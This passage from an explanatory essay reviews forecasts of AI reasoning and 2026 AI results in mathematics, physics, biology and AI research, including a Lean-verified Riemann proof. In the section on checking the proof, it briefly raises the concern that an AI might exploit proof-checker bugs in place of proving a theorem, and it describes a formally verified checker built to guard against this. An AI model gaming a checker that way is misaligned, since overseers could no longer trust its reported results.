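| 1 hour, May 2025 | 16,000 hours | 131 days | 14 | May 2030 |
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 16,000 hours | 131 days | 10 | December 2029 |

The last row starts from Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Roberts had forecast two to three hours for the middle of 2026, so his forecast was much too low on this measure. The starting point is uncertain, though, because METR's tests become unreliable above 16 hours. METR hadn't seen any sign of the growth slowing when it published that result.

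The bigger problem is that the figure measures task length by how long skilled people take, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third.

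METR takes its human times from people who finish the task. For general relativity, that means essentially one person. Einstein took eight years, but the average physicist of 1907 would probably never have developed the theory. Einstein also didn't start with a well-specified problem. He had to decide that the equivalence of gravity and acceleration was worth years of work. Roberts could reply that Einstein had a way to check his answer, because in 1915 his theory correctly accounted for a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. But a check is most useful to someone who already has a candidate theory.

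### The Einstein test

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this missing step is fundamental. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it can't get from scarce observations to those assumptions, and that it would need a simulated physical world to learn from. On this view, the exam question in Roberts's talk tests the easier half of Einstein's work.

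In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, proposed a direct test, which was to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity. Philip Ball described early attempts in *Nature*, and 张 (Zhang, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarised the findings for Chinese readers. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it clues, including the puzzling way that light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once generated the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta, but didn't develop it. It mostly failed, often producing plausible physics prose that showed no understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

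We can learn little about the best models from such failures. Far less text survives from before 1900 than goes into a modern language model, so a model restricted to it is bound to be weak. A strong modern model, however, has already been trained on text about relativity. Later information can also get into the training data despite careful dating. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model meant to exclude information from after 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

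Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues avoided the problem by training a model on made-up planetary systems whose orbits all obey Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, wrong law for each system. That is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a correct theory, but their model was specialised for orbits and lacked a language model's knowledge of physics and ability to reason in writing.

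Mullainathan also considers AI's May 2026 disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature. In the abstract of the invited conference talk *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, Raileanu similarly says that current systems can improve and recombine existing ideas but struggle to find research problems of their own. If finding research problems is the obstacle, Roberts's extrapolation predicts when AI could complete an enormous, well-defined calculation, but not when it would know which calculation to begin.

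### What Huang made of it

Huang and Grady had set out their own view of reasoning in Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act o1* in October 2024, after interviewing Brown's team. They compared o1 with AlphaGo and announced a "new scaling law", under which a model reasons better the more computation it uses while answering. They expected spending to move from large training clusters towards systems that provide computation as tasks need it. They also asked what would happen when models could think for days or decades, and whether one would solve the Riemann hypothesis.

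They recognised that the main weakness of o1's methods was the need for results that can be checked. A program can play a game of Go to the end or run a piece of code, but there is no such test for the first draft of an essay or a travel itinerary. So they expected the methods to work best in mathematics, science and programming. As investors, they concluded that the best opportunities lay with companies that adapt models to messy, specialised work.

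At AI Ascent in April 2026, Huang called 2026 the year of agents. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), she said that models, tools and harnesses (the software that runs a model through a long task) had finally come together. A better reasoner was now only one part of what she was looking for. Brown's weeks-long runs need the same combination, because GPT-5.5 can use that much time only when someone has built a system to keep it working.

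## Can AI do mathematics and physics, and carry out research by itself?

When Grady asked whether AI could help with mathematics and physics, Roberts said yes and guessed that mathematics would be easier. He later told Huang that biology would be harder than both. He based this ranking on how closely each subject resembles a game.

### "The easy domains"

Someone looking for a proof has a limited set of allowed steps and a clear finish, which is reaching the statement to be proved. Roberts pointed out that people talk about the next "move" in a proof. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, and a program can do it by generating text, which is what language models do. He made this claim only for certain types of problem, and said he was always scared of upsetting mathematicians.

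Roberts thought the hard part of physics comes before the calculation. In Sequoia Capital's transcript, he says that once a problem is set up correctly, trained people can often work out how to analyse it. They struggle more to decide which model to study, whether it captures the right problem and what anyone can learn from it. He gave the example of "What is quantum gravity?" and wondered what it would even look like to start generating tokens on that. Physicists do much of this work at blackboards, in emails and on scratch paper, and an AI company would have to collect that material before it could train a model on it.

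Biology is also messy and needs experiments. A self-sufficient AI biologist would need working robots, or people to run the experiments. So when Huang asked why AI researchers start with the subjects that terrified everyone at school, Roberts replied that "these are the easy domains". He said he couldn't understand any of what his girlfriend does in biotech.

### Two famous problems in mathematics

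An internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in May 2026. In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they form a unit square, and five if they form two equilateral triangles with unit sides that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed δ above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+δ). The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution.

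Grady's own example was much harder. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, which is off by 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x never gets much larger than the square root of x, which is 1,000 in this case. (Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers. All its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2.)

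On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Few people had expected it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the mathematician Terence Tao had said in October that the problem was still beyond AI.

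Anthropic had asked Claude to attack the hypothesis earlier in the year, but Claude failed and proved a related result instead. For the successful attempt, Alpöge started from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had dealt with a simpler, related problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000 and every solution counts as ten zeros, there can be at most 100 solutions.

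But whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. In an account Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and guided the work to a setting where that looked possible. Those ideas led him and Claude to try imitating repetition with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

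Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have produced the proof by itself, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. That seems right for this proof, but it doesn't hold for AI mathematics in general. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI released 377 results in October and got most of them from a single prompt.

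Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. That would fit well with Roberts's picture of mathematics as a game. But Alpöge describes working by analogy from a simpler problem, which doesn't sound much like brute force, and nobody yet understands the proof well enough to know whether Zador's comparison is right.

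### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released no readable paper. He published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib.
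2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several different proof checkers accepted the exported proof, which contained no code that could run and interfere with them.

The last check matters because AI models got very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof.

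So the hypothesis is true, and mathematics gives about as clear a winning signal as Roberts expected. It is less clear what people have learned from the proof. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). (Alpöge first said it was over 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke, though Marcus repeated it in earnest.) One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

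### Is a proof enough?

Mathematicians were complaining about this before the Riemann proof appeared. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians want understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. The proxy worked while people had to understand a subject deeply to prove anything important in it.

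Sanderson (2026) suggests in *If math is more than proof* that universities and journals give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have historically given a proof. There is demand for explanations. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the Riemann proof in Cambridge, the audience barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

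De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and claim that an argument is a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it. This seems too strong. 陳 (Chen, 2026) notes in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* that hundreds of theorems begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption from all of them, whether or not anyone can follow the AI's argument.

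Roberts was talking about finding proofs, so none of this refutes him, but it does make his distinction between mathematics and physics less clear. If mathematicians mainly want to know why something is true and what to ask next, much of their work has no clear winning signal either.

### A formula for gluons

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a result in theoretical physics about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding quarks together. Physicists predict what happens when gluons collide by calculating an amplitude, a number that gives the probability of each outcome. Each gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. According to a standard argument, if exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus, the simplest contribution to the amplitude is zero.

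Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues noticed that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got long, complicated expressions, which grow extremely fast as more gluons are added. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The physicists checked the result against known consistency conditions.

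This is real physics research, and guessing the general formula was a creative step. But people found the question by doubting the textbook result of zero, seeing where it might fail and calculating the cases that revealed the pattern. The AI took over after they had set up the problem, and Roberts considered that later stage easier. The result is far from experiment, because the momenta can only line up this way if they are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of time.

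### The problem Roberts named

Grady also asked for a physics equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts named the Yang–Mills mass gap, after warning that he would probably butcher the details. Yang and Mills wrote down the type of theory named after them in 1954, as 4gravitons (2026) recounts in *Yang-Mills Exists*, and physicists now use it to describe the force between quarks. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

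AI has done the first part, the existence proof. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding it. Chen reports that the second part, the mass gap, was still open at the end of November. The institute pays only if both parts are solved.

The experts' review bears directly on Roberts's argument. The committee, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal statement was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof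 passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited earlier work.

Mathlib already contained the right statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but physicists had to work out the right statement for Yang–Mills, even though that problem is about as close to pure mathematics as physics gets.

Something similar happened with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that when an outside force acts on a fluid, the solution can break down, or "blow up", in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's headline was *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and the Clay institute said the problem appeared to be solved. Chen reports that critics said using a specially designed force exploits a loophole in the problem's wording. OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the prize.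 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have since announced a proof without the force, but they hadn't released its main computation by late November.

Roberts expected this sort of disconnect. In his account, physicists produce informal explanations that work, and mathematicians later make them rigorous. Physicists had used Yang–Mills theory successfully for decades without an existence proof. AI has become superb at supplying that rigor, but there is much less evidence that it can choose a good model of something nobody understands.

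### A model in charge of a laboratory

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory, tested Roberts's third subject in an experiment they reported in February 2026. They asked GPT-5 to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid mixture using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. The cost depends on the recipe, whose many ingredients affect one another.

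GPT-5 proposed batches of recipes. Software checked that the robots could carry them out, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40%, from the previous published record of $698 per gram to $422.

People chose the goal, connected the model to the laboratory, prepared and loaded the ingredients, supervised the machines and improved some of the procedures. The team reported the result for a single test protein, and simpler optimisation programs can also search through recipes. We therefore can't tell from the 40% figure how much GPT-5's knowledge of biology contributed.

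Roberts was right that an AI biologist would need robots or human hands, and this one had both. But the experiment went better than his ordering might suggest, because OpenAI and Ginkgo had picked a part of biology that works like a game, with one number to reduce and robots that could measure it thousands of times. So the subject alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for AI, and a well-measured problem in biology may be easier than a vague one in mathematics. Most of biology isn't like this, though, because nobody can run 36,000 quick tests of whether a drug slows a disease that develops over ten years.

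### Can AI do AI research?

Roberts didn't place AI research in his order, but his reasons suggest that it should come fairly early, because it happens on computers and a researcher can measure whether a change to a model lowered its error. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

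OpenAI's figures give him some support. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company looked at tasks that researchers had given its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of them unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

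A success rate of just under half on tasks of two to four hours implies a much shorter time horizon than the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for one model in May. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is what one would expect if real research is messier than a test with automatic marking.

That month, Epoch AI found different weaknesses when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also favoured their own output over better work by people. Such a system can be very useful to a researcher who knows what to look for, but putting it in charge of a research programme would be risky.

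Roberts had hoped for something more modest. He told Huang that AI might help people understand neural networks, but said he meant tools, "not like individual intelligences just going running on their own". He compared them to Mathematica, which he used for integrals, and wanted one that would save him two weeks of studying a difficult paper. Ten thousand agents working on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours go far beyond that. In AI research, less of the work is unaided, because a person still chose and assigned each task.

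### One big model or many?

Huang asked whether all this would coalesce into "one big model that understands everything". Roberts said that things seemed to be heading that way and that the big laboratories believed it, but he warned that everything people say in this field turns out wrong. He added that the question could easily be made meaningless by bundling many specialised models together and calling the bundle one model.

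The results since then mostly favour general models. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude, which Alpöge worked with, also write emails and computer code. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems built specially for mathematics, and a year later general-purpose language models reached gold.

Specialised systems are still needed, however. A chatbot can't replace AlphaFold 3 by reasoning in words, for instance. The general models also depended on specialised tools for their best results. Claude needed Lean to show that its proof was right, and GPT-5 needed Ginkgo's robots to test its recipes.
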